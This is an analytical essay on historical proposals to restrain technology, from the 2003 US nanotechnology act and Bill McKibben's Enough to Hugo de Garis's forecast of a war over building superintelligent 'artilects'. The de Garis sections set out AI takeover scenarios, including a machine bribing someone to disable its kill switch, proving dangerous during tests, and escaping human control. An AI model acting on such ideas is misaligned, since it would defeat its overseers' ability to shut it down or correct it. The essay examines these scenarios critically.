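Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, asked the witnesses how long it would be before artificial intelligence surpassed human intelligence, and their answers ranged from 25 to 45 years, according to the hearing summary *House Science Committee*. In the following weeks he persuaded the committee to add the implications of "nonhuman intelligence" to the research the bill would support, as Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* reported. He tried but failed to reserve 5 percent of the research budget for social and ethical questions. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) described a "spirited debate" in the committee about grey goo.

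AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reported nearly universal support for the research in the House, though most of the almost three-hour debate was about possible effects on society. In that debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the committee's senior Democrat, Ralph Hall, said that some of the concerns seemed to belong to science fiction, but that the effects of tiny particles on health and the environment were a real issue. He also mentioned a new requirement, added by Sherman and a colleague, that agencies report each year on their work on social and ethical concerns.

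The final U.S. law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), requires the national programme to ensure that people consider ethical and social concerns during development, including the possible use of nanotechnology in creating "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It also requires a one-time study of whether the field needs standards or guidelines on matters such as self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and the use of nanotechnology in AI. Joy had raised these subjects, although Crichton and Sherman had at least as much to do with getting them into the law. The act authorises about $3.7 billion over four years for the research that Joy wanted to limit, and one of the programme's aims is to speed up industry's use of nanotechnology.

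Joy left Sun in 2003 and became a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 2005. He did not build an organisation or draft a treaty to advance his proposal. In October 2005 he and Kurzweil co-wrote an article for the *New York Times* after scientists published the full genome of the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918. They called the publication extremely foolish because it gave anyone with the right equipment the design of a weapon, and they asked for international agreements to limit such releases and a large programme to develop defences. The proposal included the kind of limit on dangerous knowledge that Joy wanted, but kept it narrow, as Kurzweil wanted, so that the rest of biology could continue freely. The two men never produced a similar agreement about which kinds of AI to forbid.

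## Bill McKibben's case for stopping, 2003

In *Enough* (2003), the environmental writer Bill McKibben took up the same three technologies that Joy had wanted to relinquish, but gave a different reason for stopping. McKibben was known for an early popular book on global warming. Most of *Enough* is about germline engineering, which alters the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to the child and its descendants. McKibben accepted gene therapy that affects only the patient, but he wanted people to stop before germline engineering and before the robots and nanotechnology that might replace humans.

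### The argument from meaning

McKibben opens with a marathon that he finished in 3 hours, 19 minutes and 46 seconds. The Texas Observer's *The End of Genetic Innocence* recounts that he wondered what that time would have meant if his parents had bought him genes for endurance. He could not then have known how much of the strength he felt at mile 23 was his own. McKibben also imagines an engineered girl who is happy at sixteen. She may be falling in love, or an artificial chromosome may be making her body produce more serotonin. If her parents also paid for extra intelligence, she can't be sure that even her questions are her own.

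Neither story involves an accident. McKibben reviews the possible catastrophes, but according to PopMatters' review of *Enough*, his main concern is what happens if everything goes right. He thought that people find meaning by facing their limits, above all death, and that a technology which removed the limits would remove the meaning too. This makes his case harder to answer with better engineering than one based only on danger, because he would object even to a machine that worked perfectly.

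His argument then depends on the meaning disappearing, which his critics doubted. Ronald Bailey, in Reason's *Enough Already*, replied that genes already shape everyone and that nobody consents to the ones they get. Identical twins share all their genes, yet Bailey put the correlation between them in traits such as intelligence and personality at only 60 to 70 percent. He therefore saw no reason to call an engineered child a robot. Gessert, reviewing the book for the journal *Leonardo*, thought that McKibben relied on a nostalgic idea of a true, unchanging self. He argued that Buddhist civilisations had flourished without that idea and without an epidemic of meaninglessness.

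These replies weaken McKibben's argument considerably. A girl who inherits a cheerful temperament by luck didn't earn it either, and she too could wonder whether her happiness is chemistry. The remaining difference is that somebody chose the engineered girl's temperament for her. That might well sour her relations with her parents, but it wouldn't be the end of meaning.

### Robots and artificial intelligence

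McKibben's treatment of intelligent machines is shorter and borrows a lot from Joy. He also quotes Hans Moravec. In a passage that Gessert repeats, Moravec compares an android in an Isaac Asimov story who wants to become a man to a human who wants to become an ape. McKibben took remarks like this as evidence that some of the leading innovators despise human life.

McKibben worried mainly that robots would make all human labour irrelevant and leave people with hobbies, and that people would merge with machines, live for ever and have nothing worth doing. Enthusiasts expected immortal minds to spend their time on questions such as why there is something rather than nothing. McKibben responded, "for this we trade our humanity?", a line Margaret Atwood quotes in her warm review of the book for The New York Review of Books.

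McKibben comes closest to rejecting superintelligence in a list of things that people in rich countries already have enough of, such as years of life, ease and possessions. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Please, sir, could I have less?'* quotes the end of the list: "Enough intelligence. Enough capability. Enough." The reviewer, Steven Martinovich, found the chapters on genetics troubling but was unconvinced by the prospect of machines that surpass the brain and supplant humanity.

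McKibben's argument changes when he moves from genes to machines. The engineered girl has doubts because her own body was altered, but a superintelligent computer would not alter a runner's body. Thousands of people had run a marathon faster than McKibben, and any car could have beaten him, yet he treasured the race. People also kept playing chess after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. A machine that does something better seems to take little away from people who do it for its own sake.

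The argument works better for activities that people value for their results. A medical researcher who expects a machine to find the cure soon has lost the main reason to look for it. So has a judge or a legislator whose decisions a machine would make better. That would be a real loss, though patients would probably accept it in exchange for the cure. *Germline Warfare*, in The Nation, quotes McKibben's answer that curing the ill and feeding the hungry are achievable with "our present powers" or through the steady progress of medicine. He may be right about food, but people with diseases that nobody can yet treat have less reason to be satisfied with steady progress.

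Bailey thought that each person should decide, and that people who dislike a technology can refuse it. McKibben's answer for genetics was that once some parents buy advantages for their children, others must do the same or see their own fall behind, and "there won't be moral decisions, only strategic ones". He had similarly said that television changes society even for people who never watch it. Refusing a superintelligence would be harder still, because a machine able to displace or kill people would affect those who never used it. But that is mostly an argument from danger, which justifies overriding other people's choices much more easily than does a belief about what makes life meaningful, which they may not share.

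Some unlikely readers praised the book. In *Enough Is Not Enough*, the conservative Baptist theologian Russell Moore (2007) wrote that he had expected to disagree with a "1960s hippie" but kept saying "Amen". McKibben had asked whom people would worship as their creator if a company had made their genes or if somebody had programmed them. Moore, who said he was opposed to baptising robots, thought this was a good question.

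### Technologies that societies gave up

McKibben thought that flatly calling a technology inevitable was a way to end the discussion before it started. He collected cases in which people had refused a technology to show that refusal is possible.

The oldest example comes from China, where in the early 1400s the admiral Zheng He led fleets of up to 300 ships and nearly 30,000 people as far as Arabia and Somalia. In McKibben's account, which Bailey retells, the emperors then burned the fleet, destroyed the records and made it a capital offence to build a boat with more than two masts. Historians date the last voyage to 1431–33, and usually attribute the end of the voyages to their expense, war on the northern frontier, and rivalry between officials and the palace eunuchs who ran the fleets. Smaller ships were adequate for most purposes. China did without great state fleets for centuries, but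 private merchants kept sailing abroad, often illegally, and in 1567 the government legalised much of their trade.

The Japanese case looks more impressive at first, but the shoguns seem to have let guns stagnate as a military technology without abolishing them. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and its warring lords were soon using them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who came out of the wars as rulers, restricted gunmaking in the 1600s, and Japan's armies made little further use of guns until the mid-nineteenth century. McKibben wrote that the samurai thought guns crude because any peasant could use one. The samurai also had swords and, more importantly, hardly any wars to fight. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the story famous, but later historians have qualified it. David Howell wrote in 2009 that guns were common in the countryside, where farmers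 used them against boar and deer.

McKibben's modern cases come from Western democracies. The United States banned most uses of the insecticide DDT in 1972, and other rich countries did much the same, although some tropical countries still use it against malaria. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out CFCs, the refrigerator and spray-can gases that destroy ozone. Both restrictions have lasted for decades, and manufacturers already had substitutes or could develop them. Genetically modified crops are a weaker example, because ordinary crops already fed Europe. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still plant few.

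McKibben also cited the Amish, who examine each new device and have refused tractors and home telephones. Bailey pointed out that the Amish do this while everyone around them keeps using new technology, and that any member may leave the community. Their example is a good argument for letting people abstain from a technology, but the Amish have never tried to stop anyone else from using it.

### Do these cases support a ban on AI?

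Sotala and Yampolskiy were not persuaded, observing that Japan fought in the Second World War, China now has a navy, and many American farmers grow genetically modified crops. They thought that AGI, unlike DDT and CFCs, probably has no reasonable alternatives. More generally, they objected that nobody has ever permanently given up a technology with as many uses as AGI. The sociologist James Hughes argued that even biological weapons are a poor precedent, because the countries that gave them up did not give up biology.

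The point about substitutes is good, though perhaps a little too strong. Narrow AI programs, such as those that read X-rays or translate letters, could supply some of what people want from AGI, but not all of it. The more valuable the rest is, the more tempting it would be to break the ban.

That China has a modern navy today is a strange objection to a decision its emperors made in the fifteenth century. Japan's restraint with guns lasted about 200 years, and few laws last that long. If a ban on superintelligence lasted as long, researchers would have until the 2200s to learn how to build it safely, which should please anyone who wanted a moratorium. McKibben has less reason to be pleased, since he objected to safe machines too. For him, a ban that eventually failed would only postpone the loss of meaning, although several generations would meanwhile have lived as he hoped.

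The way these renunciations ended is a bigger problem for his case. British steamships defeated China in the war of 1839–42, and American warships forced their way into Japanese harbours in 1853. Both countries had made their choice alone and fallen behind as their rivals kept improving their weapons. Distance had protected them for a long time, but it would not protect a country that stopped work on AI today. The agreement on CFCs avoided this problem because nearly every government joined it.

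Bailey argued that Chinese and Japanese rulers had suppressed these technologies to protect their own power, and that "society" had not made the choice. According to The Christian Science Monitor, McKibben admitted that only authoritarian governments had been even remotely successful in denying progress. This was too pessimistic, since democracies have restricted DDT and CFCs. Still, none of McKibben's examples is of a democracy giving up something extremely useful without a substitute.

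James McWilliams, a historian reviewing the book for The Texas Observer, called the Amish, Chinese and Japanese examples "stretches" and said McKibben was the first to admit it. McWilliams also noted that all three arose outside capitalism, and that McKibben never really asks whether companies would give up the profit. PopMatters added that Americans could not decide for scientists in Calcutta or Paris. The Nation admired the book but expected the examples to attract sarcasm.

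McWilliams agreed with McKibben that people in 2003 had one advantage over the Chinese and Japanese, which was that "the technologies don't yet exist". This is probably McKibben's best argument, because nobody had to surrender a superintelligence and no voter's job depended on one. But the argument only works until the technology exists, and it has become weaker as companies and their customers have come to rely on increasingly capable AI systems.

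### Later research on restraint

A few disputed cases would matter less if there were many others. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, described some in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had begun or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust", and nobody built the physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Maas has since listed about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study.

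Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint occurs. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop, but rarely hear about the ones that were never built. When they do hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it would never have worked. Some projects were indeed dropped because of cost or doubts about feasibility, but others ended because of political infighting, a treaty, public pressure or concern about the risk.

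It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit choice for outcomes that had practical causes. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after the 1900s to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring, but poor batteries surely contributed a lot. Teller's bomb would have given a general little that a smaller one could not. A long list of projects that governments didn't much want is weak evidence that they could refuse one they wanted badly. The nuclear programmes are better evidence because many governments wanted the bomb, but a bomb also needs fuel that inspectors can track.

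Maas found that governments and firms gave up projects more readily when the work was long and uncertain and produced nothing profitable along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. These conditions are weak or absent in AI, where developers can sell each improvement as they make it, and Maas does not claim that AI would be easy to stop. He concludes only that the record is better than rational self-interest would predict and that lawyers should study how it came about. Some people still make the claim of inevitability that McKibben attacked. In 2025 Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* replied to a company called Mechanize, which had published an essay titled "The future of AI is already written".

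### The treaty that Annas and colleagues proposed

A year before *Enough*, three lawyers proposed a treaty against part of what McKibben feared. Their "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species", published in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002), would require countries to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm deliberately altered in an inheritable way. Countries would also have to oversee fertility clinics and laboratories that work with human embryos, and could not sign with reservations. The draft leaves monitoring and enforcement to later negotiation, but the lawyers wanted a commission that would publicly denounce violators, and they wanted to create two new international crimes.

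They argued that no scientist or company has the moral right to redesign humanity, and that only a body representing everyone on Earth could decide to do it. A ban would put the burden of proof on advocates, who would have to get the law changed before proceeding. The same reasoning could support a ban on superintelligence, whether or not anyone could prove it was dangerous.

Annas and colleagues also predicted that if genetic engineering succeeded, the "posthumans" would probably regard ordinary people as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary people might anticipate this and kill the posthumans first. Annas and colleagues concluded that experiments to alter the species were potential weapons of mass destruction. McKibben too expected violence between humans and their engineered successors.

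For the prediction to come true, the modifications have to work, the people who have them have to become a separate group, and each side has to fear the other enough to attack. There is plenty of historical support for the last step. The argument for the earlier steps relies on the biologist Lee Silver, whose own timetable has humanity splitting into four species only by 2600. Sotala and Yampolskiy remark that anyone who accepts the reasoning about engineered humans could extend it to AGIs. That would remove the second step, since a machine would be a different kind of being from the start.

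The draft's main prohibition would be much harder to adapt to AI. Starting a pregnancy is a definite act that a court can recognise, and banning it would still allow most laboratory research. AI research has no obvious equivalent, because engineers could approach superintelligence through a long series of ordinary improvements.

No such treaty followed. France and Germany had asked the United Nations for a narrower treaty banning the cloning of human beings, but countries disagreed about whether it should also ban cloning embryos for research. On 6 November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks for two years, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

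National laws did more. According to the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), more than 50 countries prohibited heritable modification, and 29 of them had ratified a binding European convention. This is a better precedent than anything in Ming China, because people gave up a promising technology before it was in use, and many of them did so in democracies. It is imperfect, since the procedure was unsafe and few parents were asking for it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The laws survived this violation because two edited children threatened nobody, but after one violation of a law against superintelligence, there might be no chance to enforce it again.

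## Hugo de Garis and the war over building artilects

Annas and colleagues expected ordinary people and their engineered successors to fight. Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born AI researcher, had been predicting since 1989 that people would first fight each other over whether to build such successors, which he called "artilects", from "artificial intellects". By 2001 he expected this war to kill billions. He set out the case for a ban at length and thought its supporters would eventually kill for it, but he did not support one himself. He built artificial brains for a living and wanted artilects to exist.

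### The scenario from 1989 to 2008

De Garis wrote *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) in May 1989 for a philosophy journal. He expected computer scientists to build brain-like machines within a generation or two, and neuroscientists to use those machines to find out how the brain works. He worried about a machine that could experiment on itself, trying random changes to its own design and keeping the ones that worked. It would need a standard for judging which changes worked, and he suspected that the only one available was survival, as in biology. Such a machine might lose any sympathy for people that its makers had given it, and if materials ran short, it might decide to remove the "hungriest" of the inferior species.

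De Garis already considered a ban in this essay, but he doubted that governments could enforce one. He expected artilects in 20 to 50 years, too soon for a world state to exist, and he expected armed forces to insist on matching their rivals' robot soldiers. He thought this was a strong reason to set up at least a skeleton world government. But he also questioned whether a ban or moratorium should last for ever, since people might have a moral duty to begin the next phase of evolution. As a compromise, he suggested letting the Cosmists, who favoured artilects, build them on a distant planet. He saw that their opponents, whom he later called Terrans, might refuse even this, because the artilects could come back.

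The essay mentions a conflict on a "planetary and military scale" but gives no death toll. By 1997 the distant colony had become a cause of war in de Garis's account. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), a mailing-list message by the programmer Hal Finney, summarised an interview de Garis had given to *Wired*. In his scenario, Terrans would chase the Cosmists into space to destroy them, and the Cosmists would hurry to arm themselves. Finney pointed out that Moravec expected a calmer outcome, in which the machines in space would leave the Earth alone for some time. Finney also thought de Garis had "a ways to go before his machines take over". De Garis was then trying to evolve an artificial brain of a million neurons, about a hundred-thousandth of the number in a human brain.

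In 2001 de Garis described the war in an essay for Kurzweil's website, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), and in an online book, *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), which was printed in 2005. He condensed the argument into a paper of the same name for a 2008 conference on AGI. His timetable had slipped since 1989, when he expected artilects between about 2009 and 2039. In the 2001 book he expected researchers to need at least fifty years to begin making real progress on artificial brains, and he put the war late in the century.

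### How capable an artilect would be

De Garis supported the claim that artilects would be godlike with an estimate of computing capacity. The estimate in the conference paper starts with the brain, which has about 100 billion neurons (10¹¹). Each neuron connects to about 10,000 others (10⁴), and each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second, so the brain's total is at most about 10¹⁶ bits a second.

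To estimate the machine's speed, de Garis extended Moore's law to about 2020, when he expected computers to store one bit on a single atom. An object that fits in the hand contains about 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom can switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object performs 10³⁹ switches a second. He gives the figure as roughly 10⁴⁰, but the difference hardly matters because either number is around a trillion trillion times the figure for the brain. An artilect the size of an asteroid would perform 10⁵² switches a second, or 10³⁶ times the brain's rate.

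The hardware de Garis expected did not arrive on schedule. In 2017 IBM researchers stored one bit on a single atom, but they did it in a laboratory near absolute zero. An ordinary hard disk at the time used about 100,000 atoms per bit. De Garis also admitted that conventional circuits packed at atomic density would get hot enough to explode. His artilects therefore needed reversible computing, which in theory can avoid the heat by never erasing information, but nobody had built a useful reversible computer.

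A bigger objection is that none of these figures measures intelligence. De Garis agreed in principle. He wrote in 2008 that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's 10¹⁶ but were still far from intelligent by human standards. He thought that enormous speed was necessary but not sufficient, and that neuroscience would supply what was missing. But in the 2001 book he left out this qualification and wrote that artilects could be trillions of trillions of times "smarter" than people. This has no clear meaning, because there is no unit for measuring how many times more intelligent one mind is than another.

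Chess illustrates how little raw speed can achieve. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every possibility has about 35 times as much work to do for each further move it looks ahead. A machine 10²⁴ times as fast could look only about fifteen moves further, or seven or eight for each player. Chess programs became much stronger partly because programmers found better ways to decide which moves to examine. More neurons don't guarantee more intelligence either, since an elephant has about three times as many as a person.

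The argument for a ban doesn't depend on de Garis's figure of trillions, however. A machine with good enough programs and somewhat more hardware than a brain might outthink everyone alive, which would be enough to worry a Terran.

### The Terran case for a ban

The Terrans' main argument is that artilects might come to regard people as people regard mosquitoes, and exterminate humanity out of dislike or indifference. Since nobody could show beforehand that this would not happen, the Terrans conclude that the only way to reduce the risk to zero is never to build artilects.

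De Garis supported this with his own experience as an engineer. He made artificial neural circuits by what he called evolutionary engineering, in which a computer makes random changes to a population of circuits, tests them, keeps the best and repeats the process. The results can be more complicated than anything a person could design, and he usually didn't try to find out how they worked. He concluded that nobody could build in a rule like Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people. Engineers would not know where in the circuits to put it, and later mutations might remove it.

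Some readers of de Garis's website suggested a switch or a bomb that would let people destroy a disobedient machine. He replied that this might work for one isolated machine, but destroying a network on which the whole economy depended would be ruinous. A clever machine might also bribe somebody to disable the device, perhaps by offering a cure for cancer. He rejected factory tests too, because a machine of human ability could be dangerous during the test.

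This part of the Terran case still holds. Engineers today mostly train AI systems by a different method, in which a computer makes many small adjustments to billions of numbers, but the result is still a working system that they only partly understand. The demand for zero risk is harder to defend. People accept small chances of disaster from nuclear reactors and laboratories that study dangerous viruses, and a ban would not achieve zero risk if somebody could break it in secret.

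The Terrans also object that the Cosmists would be risking other people's lives without their consent. A Cosmist who built an artilect on an asteroid would still endanger everyone on Earth. This seems to me the most persuasive Terran argument, and it doesn't require a particular estimate of the danger, only that the danger be substantial.

The argument de Garis called the "fear of difference" is much weaker. He thought people had evolved to fear whatever is suddenly unfamiliar. He had the Terrans argue that if billions of people fear intelligent machines, that fear is a reason to stop building them, whether or not it is justified. By that reasoning, a majority could suppress any unfamiliar minority that frightened it.

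### The Cosmists and the Cyborgs

The Cosmists look at what de Garis called the "big picture". They argue that humans live about 80 years in a universe billions of years old, while artilects could live for ever, explore it and perhaps answer questions that people cannot understand. He expected Cosmism to become a religion for scientists, compatible with what they know and grand enough to inspire devotion.

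He illustrated its appeal with a story. A powerful alien visits Earth three billion years ago, when the only life is bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything with more than one cell. There are then no plants or animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis argued that if this would have been a tragedy, deciding to stop evolution at the human level would be one too, even though the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria".

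The story helps explain why somebody might want artilects, but the bacteria are a poor stand-in for humanity. As far as anyone knows, bacteria don't make plans, love their offspring or care whether they are eaten. The alien's interference also prevents some lives from beginning, whereas the Cosmists would risk the lives of people who already exist. And a Cosmist who cares about what happens over billions of years would lose little by waiting a few centuries while people learn to build artilects safely.

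The Cosmists' other arguments are mostly about why nobody will be able to stop them. De Garis expected artificial brains to become the world's largest industry, with millions of jobs depending on it. He also expected the United States and China to become rivals, with neither daring to let the other build smarter weapons. He thought that even if civilian research stopped, military laboratories would continue in secret and come to prefer recruits with Cosmist opinions. These are serious difficulties for anyone who proposes a ban, as they were when Vinge raised them in 1993, but they don't show that building artilects would be good.

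The third camp, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. In the 2001 book, de Garis treated them mainly as a branch of the Cosmists, partly to keep his scenario simple. Some of his correspondents thought the Cyborgs offered a way to avoid the war, since if people and machines merged there would be nobody left to fight.

De Garis called this naive, because it would work only if everyone made the change at the same rate. He calculated that a few cubic centimetres of atomic-scale circuitry would do around a trillion trillion times as much processing as the brain it was added to, so the human part would contribute almost nothing. In his view, a mother who had such a device put into her newborn baby would in effect kill the child, because what remained would be an artilect "in human disguise". He thought Terrans would become more frightened if they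 could not tell Cyborgs from ordinary people.

De Garis was probably right that many people would refuse. But peace requires only that the people who change slowly, or not at all, have no strong reason to fear the others. He assumed they would have such a reason, which is reasonable if his capacity figures are even roughly right. The assumption would be far less reasonable if the implants only improved someone's memory.

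### What de Garis himself wanted

De Garis spent about ten years presenting both cases without choosing a side, until friends accused him of hypocrisy. He stated his position in the 2001 book, writing "Publicly I'm Terran", because he was warning people about artilects, and "Privately I'm Cosmist". He also admitted choosing the two camps' names to favour the Cosmists.

De Garis was blunter in his essay for Kurzweil's website, where he wrote that the extinction of humanity would be a lesser tragedy than artilects never being created, since one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion people. "This sounds monstrous, and it is, in human terms", he added. Yet he also said that he was both a Cosmist and a Terran, and that a true Cosmist would have kept quiet and got on with the work. He hoped to be remembered as the father of the artificial brain, and dreaded being remembered as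 the father of "gigadeath", his word for deaths in the billions. His second wife's mother had been murdered at Auschwitz, and he wrote that he knew something of what genocide means to those left behind.

One reader asked de Garis, in effect, why he didn't stop. He answered that the research would continue without him, and that for thirty or forty years artificial brains would be useful and harmless, cleaning houses, teaching children and doing dangerous jobs. He wanted a public debate at once and a decision later, when machines began to get really intelligent. He also asked himself whether he would carry on if he were certain that billions would die as a result. He wrote that the "cold Cosmist side" of him would, but that the rest of him found the idea repulsive, and he didn't settle the question.

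De Garis recommended warning people and continuing to build. This policy depends on a long period in which machines are clever enough to alarm the public but cannot yet escape its control. He expected such a period because he thought scientists would have to work out the brain piece by piece. He conceded that he might be wrong, and that if only a few pieces were needed, artilects could accelerate out of human control "in seconds". Most people would then not know a decision was needed until it was too late to make one.

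### The steps to war

De Garis expected the trouble to start in people's homes. In his scenario, families buy robots that talk a little and replace them every few years with models that talk better, until they notice that the gap between the robots and themselves is closing. Political parties form around the question. Extremists sabotage companies and assassinate their chief executives, but most people keep buying the machines as long as they do no harm.

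In de Garis's scenario, one or more incidents then lead the United Nations to try to forbid machines above some "humanly safe" level of intelligence. His examples were a household robot that poisons its owners, soldier robots that get out of control, and a shock to the stock market that puts millions out of work. Some countries refuse. He thought Japan might be one of them, because its economy would depend on robots and it would lose sales to any rival that cheated. In time, further accidents and perhaps a trade embargo persuade the remaining countries to agree.

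De Garis was pessimistic about enforcing the ban. He thought that if building an artilect eventually required little equipment, a person could do it in a basement, and democracies would have to spy on their citizens to stop it. He imagined governments that dismissed known Cosmists from universities, watched their homes, and imprisoned for life or executed anyone who exceeded the legal limit on machine intelligence. He used the term "AIQ", for artificial intelligence quotient, as if that intelligence could be measured, but he did not explain how inspectors would measure it.

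In the 2001 version, a few hundred Cosmists then establish a secret colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining business, where they work on artilects and weapons. The Terrans find out, each side threatens the other, and the war begins. In the 2008 paper, the Terrans act sooner. They seize control of a world government, which de Garis thought would probably exist by mid-century, and start exterminating the Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists have been reading the Terrans' arguments for years and are ready to strike back.

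De Garis called the later stages of his scenario speculation and invited readers to invent better ones. He insisted only on the outcome, a war that would kill billions. He based this prediction mainly on a historical trend, a series of votes, and the claim that the Terrans would find it rational to strike first.

### The death toll

The 2008 paper contains a graph of deaths in major wars. De Garis gives 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. He extends the line to the late twenty-first century and arrives at billions of deaths.

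De Garis's extrapolation does produce the death toll he predicts. By his figures, the toll of war rose 50- to 100-fold in the roughly 130 years from Napoleon to the Second World War. If it rose as much again in the next 130 or 140 years, a war around 2080 would kill 2.5 to 10 billion people.

But three wars are very few to define a trend, and small changes to the data greatly alter the result. Many historians put the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars at several million. With a figure of 5 million, the same method gives between 500 million and 2 billion. De Garis also left out the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China that killed at least 20 million people between 1850 and 1864, as many as he gives for the First World War half a century later. Including it would break the smooth rise. Using only the two world wars would make the line so steep that the upper estimate for 2080 would be hundreds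 of billions of deaths, many times the world's population.

The decades since 1945 are also evidence, and no war in them has come near the toll of the Second World War. That may be luck, or nuclear weapons may have made the great powers cautious. Those weapons still exist, so a war that killed billions is certainly possible. They are a much better reason to fear such a war than the graph is, but they don't show how likely a war over artilects is.

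### The audience votes

De Garis usually asked people to vote at the end of his talks. In the wording he printed in 2008, he asked whether they personally felt that humanity should build artilects, "these godlike massively intelligent machines", despite the risk that very advanced ones might decide to wipe out humanity. He had expected about 10 percent to side with the Cosmists, but the votes came out around 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60. He concluded that the issue divides people deeply and that the conflict would therefore be more bitter.

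The result doesn't support that conclusion. The voters had chosen to attend a lecture about superhuman machines and had just listened to de Garis, who was devoted to building them. He doesn't say how many votes he held, where he held them, or how many people voted. The question was loaded on both sides, with "godlike" to attract people and the end of humanity to repel them, and it offered no way to answer "not yet" or "only if somebody can make them safe". National polls since 2023 have found far more worry than enthusiasm.

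Even a properly conducted vote that split evenly would not show that people were ready to fight. Voters can split evenly because both sides feel strongly, or because nearly everyone is undecided and has to pick something. De Garis thought his audiences were undecided, and wrote that most people, like himself, were "highly ambivalent". He also predicted in the 2001 book that most people would side with the Terrans once the danger became real, which would make the division much less even than his votes suggested.

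### The arithmetic of a first strike

De Garis expected the Terrans to reason that killing a few million Cosmists would be justified if it saved billions of people. They would have to strike early, because they might defeat other humans but would have no chance against artilects. He gave no calculation, though one is easy to supply.

Suppose that a strike would kill 5 million of the world's 8 billion people, and that without it there is some chance that artilects will kill everyone. The strike saves more lives than it takes, on average, if that chance is greater than 5 million divided by 8 billion, which is about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,600. Now suppose that the Cosmists fight back, as de Garis predicted, and the war kills 3 billion of 9 billion people. The chance of extinction would then have to be more than one in three for the war to save lives on average.

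The first figure depends on several assumptions, most of which are false or very doubtful, so it is a poor argument for murder, even though it looks alarmingly low. It assumes that the strike removes the danger completely, that the attackers know whom to kill and kill nobody else, and that no treaty, inspection or arrest could have reduced the risk instead. It also treats killing people on purpose as no worse than failing to save the same number.

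De Garis's own scenario contradicts the most important of these. He wrote that if saboteurs attacked a weapons laboratory, the government would replace what they had damaged and hire more Cosmists. If the Terrans won the war, a new generation of Cosmists would try again after a few decades, and after several such cycles the Cosmists would succeed. In that case, a Terran strike would kill millions of people and only delay the danger.

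The chance of retaliation also matters a great deal. If the strike had a one in ten chance of setting off the war that kills 3 billion, the expected number of deaths would be about 305 million. With a population of 8 billion, the risk of extinction would have to be nearly 4 percent to outweigh that, about sixty times the original figure.

Nobody could estimate the danger precisely enough to use such thresholds. De Garis had the Terrans ridicule the Cosmists for trying to put a number on the risk, but the Terrans would also need a number to justify a first strike. If extinction also prevents trillions of later lives, the threshold falls almost to zero, and the calculation would justify almost any massacre on almost any suspicion. I take that as a reason to distrust the calculation. This doesn't weaken the case for an ordinary ban, because a law that stops people from building a machine doesn't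 require anyone to die.

### How others received the forecast

Journalists liked the story, and CNN, the Discovery Channel and *Wired* all covered it. De Garis also attended the World Economic Forum in Davos as a scientific fellow. In the 1980s he had campaigned in the European media for the "liberation" of men from wives who lived on their husbands' earnings, and he wrote that this had taught him how to promote an ideology. One correspondent, a former reporter, warned him that journalists could bait someone like him into saying outrageous things, and that an angry public might demand a ban on AI research. De Garis replied that he would "perhaps" tone down his warnings. Another critic, whose attack he reprinted in the book, called him a "technoquack" who wanted to sell a screenplay about the end of humanity before it happened.

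Some specialists dismissed the whole subject. In *Why robots won't rule the world* (Malcolm, 2000), Chris Malcolm, a robotics researcher at the University of Edinburgh, collected arguments against the idea that robots or other superintelligent machines would displace people. He was surprised that so many well-educated people took the idea seriously, and offered to explain why it was "silly". He was responding to the general claim that robots would take over, which had appeared in newspapers and on television in many countries. If he was right, Cosmists and Terrans would have nothing to fight about, though they might still fight if enough of them disagreed with him.

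Others accepted that the machines would be built but doubted that they would lead to war. De Garis discussed the question with Kurzweil in a BBC television programme, *Human V2.0*, and later described Kurzweil as the optimist and himself as the pessimist. They agreed about how powerful the machines would become, but Kurzweil expected people to merge with them, which is what de Garis's Cyborgs want. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading who had electronic devices implanted in his own arm, went further and expected all humans to become cyborgs, which would leave no Terrans. De Garis replied to this kind of forecast that millions of people would refuse the implants, and neither Kurzweil nor Warwick had a good way to rule that out.

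AGI researchers treated de Garis as a colleague. He presented his ideas about the war at their 2008 conference, and he and Ben Goertzel, who had done much to popularise the term AGI, edited a journal's special issue on artificial brains. By then he was at Xiamen University in China, where he had about 3 million yuan in funding over four years to build an artificial brain from 15,000 evolved circuit modules. In his conference paper, he complained that philosophers were still largely unaware of the problem and called for a new field of "artilect ethics".

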